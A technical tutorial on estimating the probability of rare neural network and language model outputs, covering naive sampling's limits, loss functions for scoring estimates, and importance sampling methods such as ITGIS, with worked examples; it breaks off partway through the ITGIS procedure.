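# Estimating the Probability of Rare Neural Network Outputs Without Monte Carlo Sampling

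## What is being estimated

Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating how often a neural network gives a certain kind of output when that output is too rare to appear in any practical number of trial runs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and anyone who has those numbers can run it on as many inputs as their computing resources allow. Counting works well if the output appears about once in a hundred runs. But if it appears once in a billion, a million runs will almost certainly show nothing, and a count of zero fits a true rate of one in a billion about as well as one in a trillion. AI safety researchers care about such rates because some failures would be unacceptable even once.

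Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the problem a general form that later papers build on. It has three ingredients: an input distribution D, meaning a formally specified probability distribution from which the inputs come; a model M, which turns an input x into an output M(x); and a yes-or-no property C, which equals 1 when an output has the property and 0 when it does not. The quantity they want is

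Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is a random draw from D.

The event C(M(x)) = 1 is the target event. C can be as simple as "the output is above 4", or much more elaborate. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post that accompanies the paper, gives the example of a catastrophe detector, which labels each output of a model as catastrophic or not. It also formalises the vague event "the model writes buggy code" by counting code as buggy if GPT-4, when asked whether it contains bugs, gives a reply that ends in "yes". This may be a poor definition of a bug, but the mathematics requires only a definite one.

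### Layers, weights and logits

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector), forms weighted sums of them, and applies a fixed, simple function to each sum. The multipliers in those sums are the weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. The simple function is called the activation function. The usual choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU, a stack of layers could compute only weighted sums of its inputs. The vector that a layer computes for a given input is that layer's activation, with one entry for each unit, or neuron.

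Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, work with the plainest architecture, the multilayer perceptron or MLP. (The first author is a different Wu.) With two hidden layers of ReLUs, their definition reads

M(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁ x)),

where each W is a table of weights and ReLU acts on every entry of its vector separately.

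A language model takes a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its final layers produce one activation vector from that string. Multiplying this vector by a final table of weights gives a score, called a logit, for each token that could come next. The small language models in Wu and Hilton's experiments produce 48,262 logits for every input, one for each token in their vocabulary. The program running the model can then choose the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding or sampling at temperature 0, or choose at random, favouring tokens with higher logits.

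A Gaussian is the bell-shaped distribution, and a standard Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds t. Q(1) is about 0.16, Q(2) about 0.023 and Q(4) about 0.00003, so doubling the threshold from 2 to 4 divides the probability by roughly 700. Any weighted sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian, so estimating these probabilities would be trivial if networks consisted only of weighted sums. But a ReLU turns a standard Gaussian into exactly zero half the time, so its output is no longer Gaussian.

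### Thresholds and top tokens

Two kinds of target event are common, and both fit the general form. The first is "output above a threshold", where the output is a number y and C(y) = 1 when y exceeds some fixed τ. An earlier paper, *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018), uses nearly this form for networks that classify images or steer aircraft. It defines a score s(x) that is at least zero exactly when the network violates some requirement, and considers the probability that s(x) ≥ 0 under a chosen distribution of inputs. In one example, x describes the positions and velocities of two aircraft, and a violation is an event that causes a collision. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same form to whole responses. One of its scores is the number of tokens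 the model generates, so the target event is a response longer than τ tokens.

Wu and Hilton study the event that the model's top token is a particular token t, which means that the logit of t is larger than every other logit. This too is a threshold event, since it occurs when the logit of t minus the largest other logit is above zero. They picked tokens whose probability of being the top token is between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. They acknowledge that a single token is an unrealistic thing to worry about, since a filter could block it, but a researcher can check exactly whether the event occurred on every run.

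The event can also be defined in terms of the network's activations. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the logits depend on the input only through the final activation vector. Token t therefore has the highest logit exactly when this vector lies in a certain region of activation space. An estimator can work with that region directly, without having to find an input that leads there.

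The probability depends on the input distribution D as much as on the model M. Wu and Hilton use distributions that draw each token independently, such as random strings of hexadecimal characters or English words picked by frequency without regard for grammar. Eshra and colleagues draw a Gaussian vector and convert it to text through the vocabulary of a second language model, so changing that second model changes the prompts and the probability. They warn readers to treat the results as controlled reference measures, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The same warning applies to most estimates in this literature so far, because their D differs from the inputs a model will receive in deployment.

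### Random inputs and random responses

With greedy decoding, the same prompt always gives the same response, so all the randomness in Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] comes from the draw of x. If a system samples its tokens at random, the response to a fixed prompt also varies, and a harmful response may be rare among many harmless ones.

Some researchers estimate a probability over responses to a fixed prompt and others over prompts, and a paper's title does not always make clear which. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, fix a query and estimate the probability that a random response to it is harmful. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also fix the prompt and ask how often a small model trained on children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. The most recent paper,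 *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), also reports a separate estimate for each prompt, and its target events include toxic stories. Wu and Hilton, and Eshra and colleagues, vary the prompt and use greedy decoding.

The gap between the two can be large. Angell and colleagues gave several models 313 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The 74.0% is not the probability of a harmful answer, because a request counts in full even if 9,999 of its 10,000 responses were refusals.

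*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a clean way to combine the two sources of randomness, the query and the response. It defines the elicitation probability p(x) of a query x as the chance that a random response to x shows the behaviour. When x is drawn at random from D, p(x) is also random, and its average is the chance that a random response to a random query shows the behaviour. Estimating the share of queries with p(x) above some threshold is again low probability estimation, with p(x) in place of the output.

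An invented case shows how far apart the figures can be. Suppose model A misbehaves every time on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, while model B misbehaves on every prompt with probability one in a million. Averaged over prompts and responses, both have a rate of one in a million. Under greedy decoding A keeps that rate, but B drops to zero, because its most likely response is always harmless. Hold one ordinary prompt fixed and sample responses, and the positions reverse: A shows zero and B shows one in a million. An evaluator who used a figure of one kind as if it were the other would clear one of these models by mistake. (Formally, one could count the random numbers that drive the sampling as part of x, and the definition would then cover everything at once. But that changes D, and so it changes the question.)

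### A network with two neurons

A very small network makes it possible to check every method against a known answer. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent standard Gaussians, and its output is

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂).

The target event is "output above 4". All the weights are 1, apart from the zeros that keep the two neurons separate.

Splitting the calculation by the signs of the inputs makes the ReLUs easy to handle. If both inputs are negative, the output is 0 and the event cannot happen, which leaves two cases.

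If only x₁ is positive, the output is x₁, so the event occurs when x₁ > 4 and x₂ ≤ 0. The inputs are independent, so this has probability Q(4) × ½. The case where only x₂ is positive has the same probability, so the total for exactly one positive input is Q(4), about 0.0000317.

*Both positive.* Now the output is x₁ + x₂. Turn the axes by 45 degrees and define u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. A pair of independent standard Gaussians looks the same from every angle, so u and v are independent standard Gaussians too. The condition x₁ + x₂ > 4 becomes u > 2√2, which is about 2.83, and the condition that both inputs are positive becomes |v| < u. For a given u, the second condition holds with probability 1 − 2Q(u). Writing φ for the standard Gaussian density, the probability of this case is the integral of φ(u)(1 − 2Q(u)) from 2√2 to infinity. The derivative of Q² is −2φQ, so the integral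 comes out exactly as

Q(2√2) − Q(2√2)² ≈ 0.0023389 − 0.0000055 = 0.0023334.

Adding the cases gives 0.0023651, or about 0.0024, roughly one input in 423.

About 98.7% of this probability comes from the case where both inputs are positive, because two moderately unusual inputs are much more likely than one extreme input. The Gaussian density falls with distance from the origin, and the nearest point where two positive inputs add up to 4 is (2, 2), at distance 2.83. If only one input is positive, it has to reach 4 by itself, so the nearest point is at distance 4.

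A few thousand random inputs would reveal an event with probability one in 423, so it is not rare by the standards of this subject. The same derivation works for any positive threshold t and gives a probability of Q(t/√2) − Q(t/√2)² + Q(t). At t = 8 this is about 0.0000000077, or one in 130 million, which is too small to estimate practically by sampling inputs and counting occurrences in a sizeable network.

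Exact calculations like this become impractical as networks grow. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) applies the same method to larger networks, splitting a ReLU into its negative and non-negative cases so that it is linear in each. Two neurons have four sign patterns, but a layer of 256 can have 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, so the algorithm splits only some neurons and bounds the rest.

In the two-neuron calculation, the inputs vary and the weights are fixed. Much of deep learning theory instead averages over random weights for a given input. For example, if the input is fixed at (2, 2) and the two weights in the final sum are independent standard Gaussians, the output is Gaussian with variance 8 and exceeds 4 with probability Q(√2), about 0.079. This probability describes a population of networks and has no bearing on the 0.0024 calculated for the original network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues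 borrow terms from physics, calling an average over inputs for one given network "quenched" and an average over the choice of weights "annealed". Low probability estimation concerns quenched averages. The distinction is easy to miss in their paper because their test networks have random weights, but they estimate a separate probability for each network and compare it with the true value for that network before averaging the errors.

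### What the methods need and what they return

The choice of method depends first on what the user has access to. Eshra and colleagues need only prompts and responses, so they can test a commercial model from outside. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues need every weight and an input distribution in closed form (one given by a formula, such as a Gaussian), but they run no inputs through the network. Other methods need gradients, which measure how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Parulekar and Liu note that importance sampling over inputs requires the exact probability of each input under D, which is available for independently drawn tokens but may not be for natural text.

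Methods also differ in whether they produce an estimate, which should be close to the true probability but may be too high or too low, or a guaranteed bound, which is proved to lie above or below it. Wang and Tsiotras compute both upper and lower bounds, as does *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the output's whole distribution function. Toolboxes such as *SAVER* (2024) verify from samples, so their results hold with a chosen level of confidence, which is weaker than proof.

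| Family | Basic idea | Needs | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | Run random inputs and count | Samples from D | Estimate, or a limit at a chosen confidence |
| Importance sampling | Sample where the event is common, then reweight | Samples; probability of each input under both distributions; often gradients | Estimate |
| Multilevel splitting | Multiply the probabilities of a chain of less rare events | Samples; a graded score; a way to vary inputs in keeping with D | Estimate |
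| Extrapolation from extreme scores | Extend the trend of the highest scores observed | Samples, each with a continuous score | Estimate |
| Activation extrapolation | Fit a distribution to activations or logits | Sampled activations or logits; for some versions, the last layer's weights | Estimate |
| Cumulant propagation | Carry a summary of the distribution through each layer | All weights; closed-form D; no samples | Estimate |
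| Guaranteed bounds | Enclose the event between simpler ones | All weights; D with computable probabilities for simple regions | Lower and upper bounds |

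## Why naive sampling fails for rare events, and how an estimate is scored

Naive sampling is the default way to estimate a probability, so any other method needs to improve on it. An evaluator runs the network on N independent random inputs, counts the K runs that show the target event (the hits), and reports K/N. If the event has probability p, the expected number of hits is Np, so K/N is right on average for any p. However, a single estimate can be far from p.

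### The cost of a given accuracy

Let Z equal 1 if a run shows the event and 0 if it does not. Since Z² = Z, the average of Z² is p, and the variance of Z is p − p² = p(1 − p). Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N, so the variance of the estimate is

p(1 − p)/N.

Its square root is the typical size of the error. For a fixed N this shrinks as p shrinks, which sounds like good news, but an error of one in a million is negligible when p is one in ten and ruinous when p is one in a billion. The useful quantity is the relative error, the typical error divided by p:

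√(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(Np)), or about 1/√(Np) when p is small.

Accuracy depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of hits. A relative error of 10% requires 100 expected hits, or about 100/p runs. Reducing the error to 1%, the example in *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013), requires about 10,000/p runs.

These are typical errors, and roughly a third of estimates will be further off. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) studies the event that a network's output exceeds a threshold. It sets the stricter goal of a relative error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 10% and δ = 5%, this requires about 384/p runs under the usual Gaussian approximation.

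The table shows how many runs are needed for a 10% relative error, and what an evaluator gets from 65,536 runs (2¹⁶), the number Wu and Hilton allowed each of their methods.

| p | Runs for 10% relative error | Relative error with 65,536 runs | Chance of no hit in 65,536 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 9,900 | 3.9% | practically 0 |
| 10⁻³ | 99,900 | 12% | practically 0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 million | 39% | 0.14% |
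| 10⁻⁵ | 10 million | 124% | 52% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 million | 391% | 94% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 billion | 1,235% | 99.3% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10 billion | 3,906% | 99.93% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 100 billion | 12,353% | 99.993% |

For the two-neuron network with its threshold at 8, where p is about 7.7 × 10⁻⁹, estimating p with a 10% relative error takes about 13 billion runs. A laptop can run a two-neuron network that many times, but a language model that takes a tenth of a second per input would need about 41 years.

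Sampling does not often do better than the variance formula suggests. An estimate of zero is off by 100% of p, so getting within, say, 50% of the truth requires at least one hit. The chance of at least one hit in N runs is at most Np, so with N = 1/(100p), sampling misses the target at least 99% of the time. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) shows more generally that if Np tends to zero as the event becomes rarer, the probability of missing the relative-error target tends to one. When p falls exponentially as a threshold rises, a number of runs that grows only polynomially with the threshold is therefore too small.

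Specialists in rare-event simulation look for two properties that naive sampling lacks. The first is logarithmic efficiency, which means that the number of runs needed for a fixed relative accuracy grows roughly like log(1/p). At p = 10⁻⁹ this is only about 21, before multiplying by the method's constant. The second, stronger property is bounded relative error, which means that the relative error stays below a fixed limit however rare the event becomes.

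### A one-in-a-million event in 65,536 runs

If p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 65,536, the expected number of hits is about 0.066. The chance of no hits is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^65,536, or about 93.7%, and the estimate is then zero. The chance of exactly one hit is 6.1%, and the estimate is then 1/65,536, about 15 times too high. In the remaining 0.2% of cases, there are two or more hits and the estimate is at least 30 times too high.

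So no possible outcome of this experiment comes within a factor of 15 of the truth. The estimate is still unbiased, because the zeros and the occasional gross overestimates average out to the true probability, but that is little help to an evaluator who runs the experiment once and gets one or the other. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) accordingly counts an estimate of zero as a substantial error, however small p is.

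### Answering zero without running the network

At such probabilities, an evaluator could get a lower mean squared error by skipping the experiment and always answering zero. The proof takes a few lines. The answer zero is off by exactly p, so its mean squared error is p². Naive sampling is unbiased, so its mean squared error equals its variance, p(1 − p)/N. Sampling is worse when

p(1 − p)/N > p².

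Dividing by p and multiplying by N gives 1 − p > Np, or p < 1/(N + 1), which is about 1/N for any realistic N. In the example with p = 10⁻⁶, sampling has a mean squared error about 15 times that of answering zero.

Wu and colleagues include "always answer zero" among their baselines for this reason, and a new method has to beat it to show that it has learned anything. The comparison also exposes a weakness of mean squared error, because zero scores best even though it is the same answer for every network and event and so cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

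### What sampling still provides

The variance formula contains p and N and nothing else. The number of inputs, the number of layers and the shape of the input distribution do not appear in it. Compare this with laying a regular grid over the input space: ten values for each of 100 inputs would mean 10¹⁰⁰ runs. A bigger network makes each run more expensive, but it does not increase the number of runs required. Wu and colleagues concede that this is an advantage over their own sample-free algorithms, whose error grows with the number of layers. (Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spaces the inputs more evenly than chance would, improved on plain sampling by a factor of only about 1 to 10 in their tests.)

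A count of zero also carries some information, because it rules out large values of p. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing no hit in N runs is (1 − p)^N. Set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves p ≈ 3/N. If the true probability were higher than that, a clean run of N inputs would happen less than 5% of the time. An evaluator can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that p is below 3/N. After 65,536 runs without a hit the limit is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, and for 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. (The confidence describes the procedure, which gives a limit below the true value at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular p has a 95% chance of lying below the limit.)

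Setting an upper limit on a probability takes fewer runs than estimating it, 3/p instead of 100/p, but that is still far too many for the events of interest. Showing that an event is rarer than one in a billion takes 3 billion runs without a hit. The network's true rate also has to be well below the limit for the network to have a fair chance of passing. If the true rate is a tenth of the limit, the network passes about 74% of the time, and if it equals the limit, only 5% of the time.

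A developer who tests a million inputs and sees no failures can claim a failure rate below three in a million. Over a billion uses with inputs from the same distribution, a rate just under that limit would produce about 3,000 failures on average.

### Training on inputs that never include the event

The same problem affects training. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, draws a batch of inputs, calculates how the average loss on the batch changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. An event that does not occur in the batch adds nothing to this calculation.

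Suppose a training run uses ten million inputs, and an event with probability 10⁻⁸ has a loss of 100 million, while ordinary inputs have a loss of about 1. The event then contributes 10⁻⁸ × 10⁸ = 1 to the expected loss, about as much as all the ordinary inputs together. But there is about a 90% chance that the event never occurs in training, in which case the final weights are the same as if the event had no loss. In the other 10% of cases, at least one batch produces an enormous gradient. The gradient is correct on average over many hypothetical training runs, but the developer deploys the model from a single run.

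Wu and colleagues give this as a main reason for wanting other estimators. If a method could estimate the event's probability without sampling the event, and the estimate changed smoothly with the weights, a developer could train the network to reduce that estimate directly. A network may avoid a rare failure anyway because what it learned from common inputs happens to carry over, but training has not tested whether it does.

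### Known probabilities for testing

To compare estimators, researchers need target events whose probabilities they already know. Wu and Hilton estimated these probabilities by naive sampling with a far larger budget, 2³² or about 4.3 billion runs for each model and input distribution. Parulekar and Liu apply the relative error formula to these reference values and get about 4.8% at p = 10⁻⁷, about 15% at 10⁻⁸, and about 48% at 10⁻⁹, where the estimate is based on about four hits.

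That is tolerable when estimators are wrong by factors of ten or a thousand, as many are, but it means small differences at the rare end can't be trusted. The reference rates may also be slightly biased. A token enters the test set only if its measured rate is at least 10⁻⁹, so some tokens near that cutoff probably got in by luck, and their true rates are lower than their reference rates.

### Why squared error ignores the tail

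Once the reference values exist, a researcher has to combine the errors on hundreds of events into one score. The average squared error, (p − q)², where p is the true probability and q is the estimate, works badly when the probabilities span several powers of ten.

If a method overestimates two probabilities, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, by a factor of ten, its squared errors are 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ and 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷. The relative errors are equal, but the first counts 100 million times as much as the second. If the method instead estimates the rarer event's probability as 10⁻⁶, a thousand times too high, the squared error is about 10⁻¹², the same as for a 10% error on the more common event. An average of squared errors therefore depends almost entirely on the most probable events, so a method could give meaningless estimates for everything rarer than one in a million without any visible effect on its score.

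### Scores that depend on the ratio

Wu and Hilton instead used a loss based on the Itakura–Saito divergence, which came from research on speech signals:

D(p, q) = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero when the estimate q equals the true probability p and positive otherwise. Because it depends only on the ratio p/q, a given relative error gives the same loss at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. It penalizes an underestimate more heavily than an overestimate by the same factor. For an estimate ten times too low, p/q is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.30 − 1, about 6.7. For an estimate ten times too high, p/q is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.30 − 1, about 1.4. The gap widens quickly for larger errors, because the loss grows roughly in proportion to the error factor for underestimates but only with its logarithm for overestimates.

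Squared error in log space, (ln p − ln q)², also depends only on the ratio of p to q, but it is symmetric, so overestimating or underestimating by a factor of ten gives the same error of 5.3. Wu and Hilton report qualitatively the same results under both measures. They preferred Itakura–Saito because it is a proper scoring rule and squared log error is not.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who is unsure of the true probability minimizes her expected loss by reporting her actual probability that the event occurs. Suppose she thinks p is either 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹, with equal chances. Her probability that the event occurs on the next run is the average of the two, about 5 × 10⁻⁶. If she reports an estimate q, her expected Itakura–Saito loss is E[p]/q + ln q, plus terms that do not involve q. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives −E[p]/q² + 1/q = 0, so the best estimate is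 q = E[p]. Squared log error is instead smallest when ln q equals the average of ln p, which here means q = 10⁻⁷, fifty times lower. Over a million runs she should expect about five failures, but this estimate implies 0.1. Squared log error therefore encourages an uncertain forecaster to underestimate the risk, which is bad for safety work.

Wu and colleagues use a third measure of accuracy, relative root mean squared error. They first sort the events into bins that each cover a factor of ten, so that the largest probabilities don't dominate. Within each bin, they divide the square root of the average of (p − q)² by the square root of the average of p². Naive sampling of a single event scores 1/√(Np), and answering zero scores exactly 100%. No underestimate can score worse than 100%, but an overestimate can, so the asymmetry is the opposite of the Itakura–Saito loss's.

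| Estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | Squared log error | Relative root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times too low | 992 | 47.7 | 99.9% |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 5.3 | 90% |
| Exactly right | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 5.3 | 900% |
| 1,000 times too high | 5.9 | 47.7 | 99,900% |
| Zero | infinite | infinite | 100% |

In the last column, an estimate a thousand times too low looks almost ten times better than one ten times too high, which would alarm someone who wants to avoid missing a real danger. Mean squared error is still the natural measure for Wu and colleagues' question of whether their estimator beats sampling when both use the same amount of computation.

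### Estimates of exactly zero

The table also shows that the main practical difficulty with both ratio-based losses is that a single estimate of zero makes the average loss infinite. Many methods often return zero. Naive sampling does so for most of the range in question, and importance sampling does so whenever its search finds no input that triggers the event.

Wu and Hilton's remedy is to transform every method's output before scoring it. An estimate x becomes

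ax^c + b,

with a, b and c chosen to minimise the loss. On a logarithmic scale, ax^c shifts and stretches the estimates, which removes any consistent bias. The small constant b lifts the zeros to a positive value and barely affects the larger estimates. They fit the three numbers separately for each method and input distribution. To guard against overfitting they use leave-one-out cross-validation, which means scoring each token with a fit made from the other tokens.

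With this correction, the score measures how much information a method's output contains about the true probabilities. A method whose answers were always exactly a thousand times too high would score perfectly, since a = 1/1,000 corrects them. The uncorrected output could therefore be far less accurate than the score suggests. Parulekar and Liu object that the fit also requires the true probabilities of similar events, which nobody would have in a real application. Their objection is sound if the goal is a usable number, but the corrected score is defensible for deciding which line of research looks promising, because researchers may later find a way to remove a consistent bias.

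### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

In July 2026 Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no such correction. With p again as the truth and q as the estimate, the loss on one event is

B(p, q) = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q.

The integral adds up the distance from the true probability at every t between p and q, and the factor (t + ε)^(−α) gives more weight to values of t closer to zero. Only an underestimate includes values below the true probability, so raising α penalizes underestimates more relative to overestimates. The small positive constant ε keeps the weight finite at t = 0. The score for a set of events is the average of their losses, each multiplied by p^(α − 2 − γ).

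The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 and with ε negligible, an estimate that is off by a factor of ten in either direction has a loss of about 3.0. With ε = 0, α = 2 reproduces the Itakura–Saito loss exactly and α = 0 gives half the squared error. The suggested values for a catastrophic-risk audit are 3 to 6, which penalize underestimates severely. At α = 4, the loss for an estimate ten times too low is 1,750 times the loss for one ten times too high, compared with about 4.8 times for Itakura–Saito.

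With γ = 0, the multiplier cancels the effect of an event's rarity, so equal relative errors count almost equally. With γ = 1, an event ten times rarer counts ten times as much, which also gives more weight to the events with the noisiest reference values.

The remaining parameter, ε, determines the penalty for an estimate of zero, and its value is partly a matter of taste. Parulekar and Liu set it to 3.5 × 10⁻¹² in their α = 1.5 comparison. Under their formula, the penalty for answering zero is then about 30 when the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 when it is 10⁻⁵. A larger penalty for the likelier event is sensible, but both figures depend on the choice of ε. When they varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the scores of methods that often return zero fell steeply as ε grew, but their main comparisons held over essentially the whole range.

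They used the loss, where lower is better, to compare four methods on Wu and Hilton's language models and tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition is an activation extrapolation method that treats two parts of the activation as independent. Their own method applies multilevel splitting to activations. The other two are Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods, and the table gives the better of these in each case.

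| Model | α | Quadratic logit decomposition | Splitting on activations | Better importance sampling method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.5 | 67 | 17 | 225 |
| 2 layers | 1.5 | 54 | 51 | 443 |
| 4 layers | 1.5 | 47 | 28 | 380 |
| 1 layer | 2 | 8 | 670 | 84,000 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 2,017 | 20,500 | 285,000 |
| 4 layers | 2 | 857 | 4,547 | 279,000 |

The ranking of the two activation methods reverses between α = 1.5 and α = 2. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to give estimates that are too high, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting method is closer to the truth on the whole, but a few of its estimates are far too low, and these dominate the average loss when α = 2. An estimate 10,000 times too low has an Itakura–Saito loss of nearly 10,000, while one 10,000 times too high has a loss of about 8. Parulekar and Liu find the same reversal with the older losses, so the new loss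 did not create it. Splitting does better on squared log error, and quadratic logit decomposition does better on Itakura–Saito.

The results for the importance sampling methods change more. These methods performed best in Wu and Hilton's experiments, after the fitted correction, but here they come last at every model size and both values of α. Much of the difference must come from their many estimates of zero, which the correction had repaired and which now count in full. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the published code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved its results, so the scoring is not the only difference between the two comparisons.

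The splitting method's lead at α = 1.5 is also less secure than the averages suggest. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest hits in the reference sample, splitting no longer consistently beat quadratic logit decomposition. Among tokens with at least 2,000 reference hits, the most common in the test, quadratic logit decomposition did better on the 2-layer and 4-layer models. Splitting did better on the rarer tokens, and noise in the reference values does not seem to explain this advantage. For tokens with 50 to 200 hits, whose reference values have a relative error of at most about 14%, splitting had the lower loss on all three models.

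## Sampling methods designed for rare events

Naive sampling uses almost all of its runs on inputs that don't produce the rare output. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting, both well established in statistics, use their runs more efficiently. They still run the network on sampled inputs, but they can estimate probabilities that would take naive sampling billions of runs, so they are the benchmark for any sample-free estimator.

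### The importance sampling identity

Write D(x) for the probability of input x under the input distribution, and shorten C(M(x)) to C(x). The probability to estimate is

p = Σ D(x) C(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs. Now take a second distribution R, the proposal distribution. It must give a positive probability to every input that can occur under D and shows the event. Multiplying and dividing each term by R(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

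p = Σ R(x) · [D(x)/R(x)] · C(x).

The right-hand side is an average over draws from R. An evaluator can therefore estimate it by drawing N inputs from R, running the network on each, adding up the weights w(x) = D(x)/R(x) of the inputs that produce the event, and dividing by N. If an input produces the event and is a thousand times more likely under R than under D, it adds a thousandth to the sum.

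The estimate is correct on average for every valid R, but its variance depends heavily on R. The variance is (E_R[w²C] − p²)/N, where E_R is the average over draws from R. The best R is D restricted to the inputs that show the event. Every draw is then a hit with weight p, so a single run gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this R, because computing its weights requires knowing p. A good R approximates it by producing hits often, with the different kinds of hit in the same proportions as under D.

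### A Gaussian above 5

Let x be a standard Gaussian and the target event be x > 5, so p = Q(5), about 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. Naive sampling needs about 3.5 × 10⁸ draws for a relative error of 10%.

Take as the proposal a Gaussian with variance 1 centred at 5. With densities in place of probabilities, the weight is

w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−5)²/2) = e^(12.5 − 5x).

Half of the draws now land above 5. A draw at exactly 5 counts as 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ of a hit, and a draw at 6 counts as 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, because the proposal raises the probability density at 6 by a much larger factor than at 5.

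The variance depends on E_R[w²C], which is the integral of φ(x)e^(12.5 − 5x) from 5 to infinity, where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Completing the square gives φ(x)e^(−5x) = e^(12.5)φ(x + 5), so the integral equals e²⁵Q(10), or about 5.49 × 10⁻¹³. Dividing by p² gives 6.68, and subtracting 1 leaves a relative variance of 5.68 for a single draw. A relative error of 10% corresponds to a relative variance of 0.01, which takes 5.68/0.01, or about 570 draws. Importance sampling needs roughly 600,000 times fewer draws than naive sampling to reach that error.

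### What happens when the proposal misses a region

Suppose the target event also occurs when x is below −4. Q(4) is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so this is by far the more likely way for the event to happen. But the proposal centred at 5 produces a value below −4 only about once in 10¹⁹ draws. An evaluator who makes 570 draws will see about 285 hits, all above 5, and will report a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 110 times too low, with an apparent error of about 10%.

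The identity still holds, and the estimator's true variance is huge because a draw below −4 would have a very large weight. But she has to estimate the error from her draws, and she can't detect the problem from them. Taking more draws narrows the error bar, but the estimate is still wrong.

One partial safeguard is to draw a tenth of the inputs from D itself and use the density of the whole mixture in the weights. No weight can then exceed 10, so the method can't do much worse than naive sampling with a tenth of the budget. This would help little in the example, since 57 draws from D would almost certainly miss the region below −4 as well. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) describes a procedure that seeks coverage first and then refines the proposal, with an explicit control on variance. Nobody can see where the regions where the rare event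 occurs are for a language model, as they can for one Gaussian variable, so a small apparent error from importance sampling is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

### ITGIS: reweighting each token separately

Wu and Hilton built two importance sampling methods to estimate the probability that a chosen token t gets the highest logit. Their inputs are strings of 21 to 34 tokens, with each token drawn independently.

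Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, or ITGIS, keeps the tokens independent but changes how likely each one is at each position. The new probability of token v at position i is proportional to

Dᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/T),

where Dᵢ(v) is the original probability and sᵢ(v) is a score for how much v at that position raises the logit of t. The score comes from the gradient, which gives a linear approximation to the change in the logit if v replaced the current token. T is a tuning constant, and a small T moves the proposal further from D.

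The scores ought to be averages over draws from the proposal, but the proposal depends on the scores. ITGIS gets around this by refining them in turn:

1. Set all scores to zero, so that the first proposal is D itself.
2. Draw a batch of 256 inputs from the current proposal, run the network on each, and compute the gradients.
3. Add up the weights of the hits in the batch and divide by 256. This is one estimate of p.
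4. Average the gradients over the batch and blend them into the scores, with the influence of older batches fading by a factor of 0.9 each time.
5. Repeat for 256 batches and report the average of the 256 estimates.

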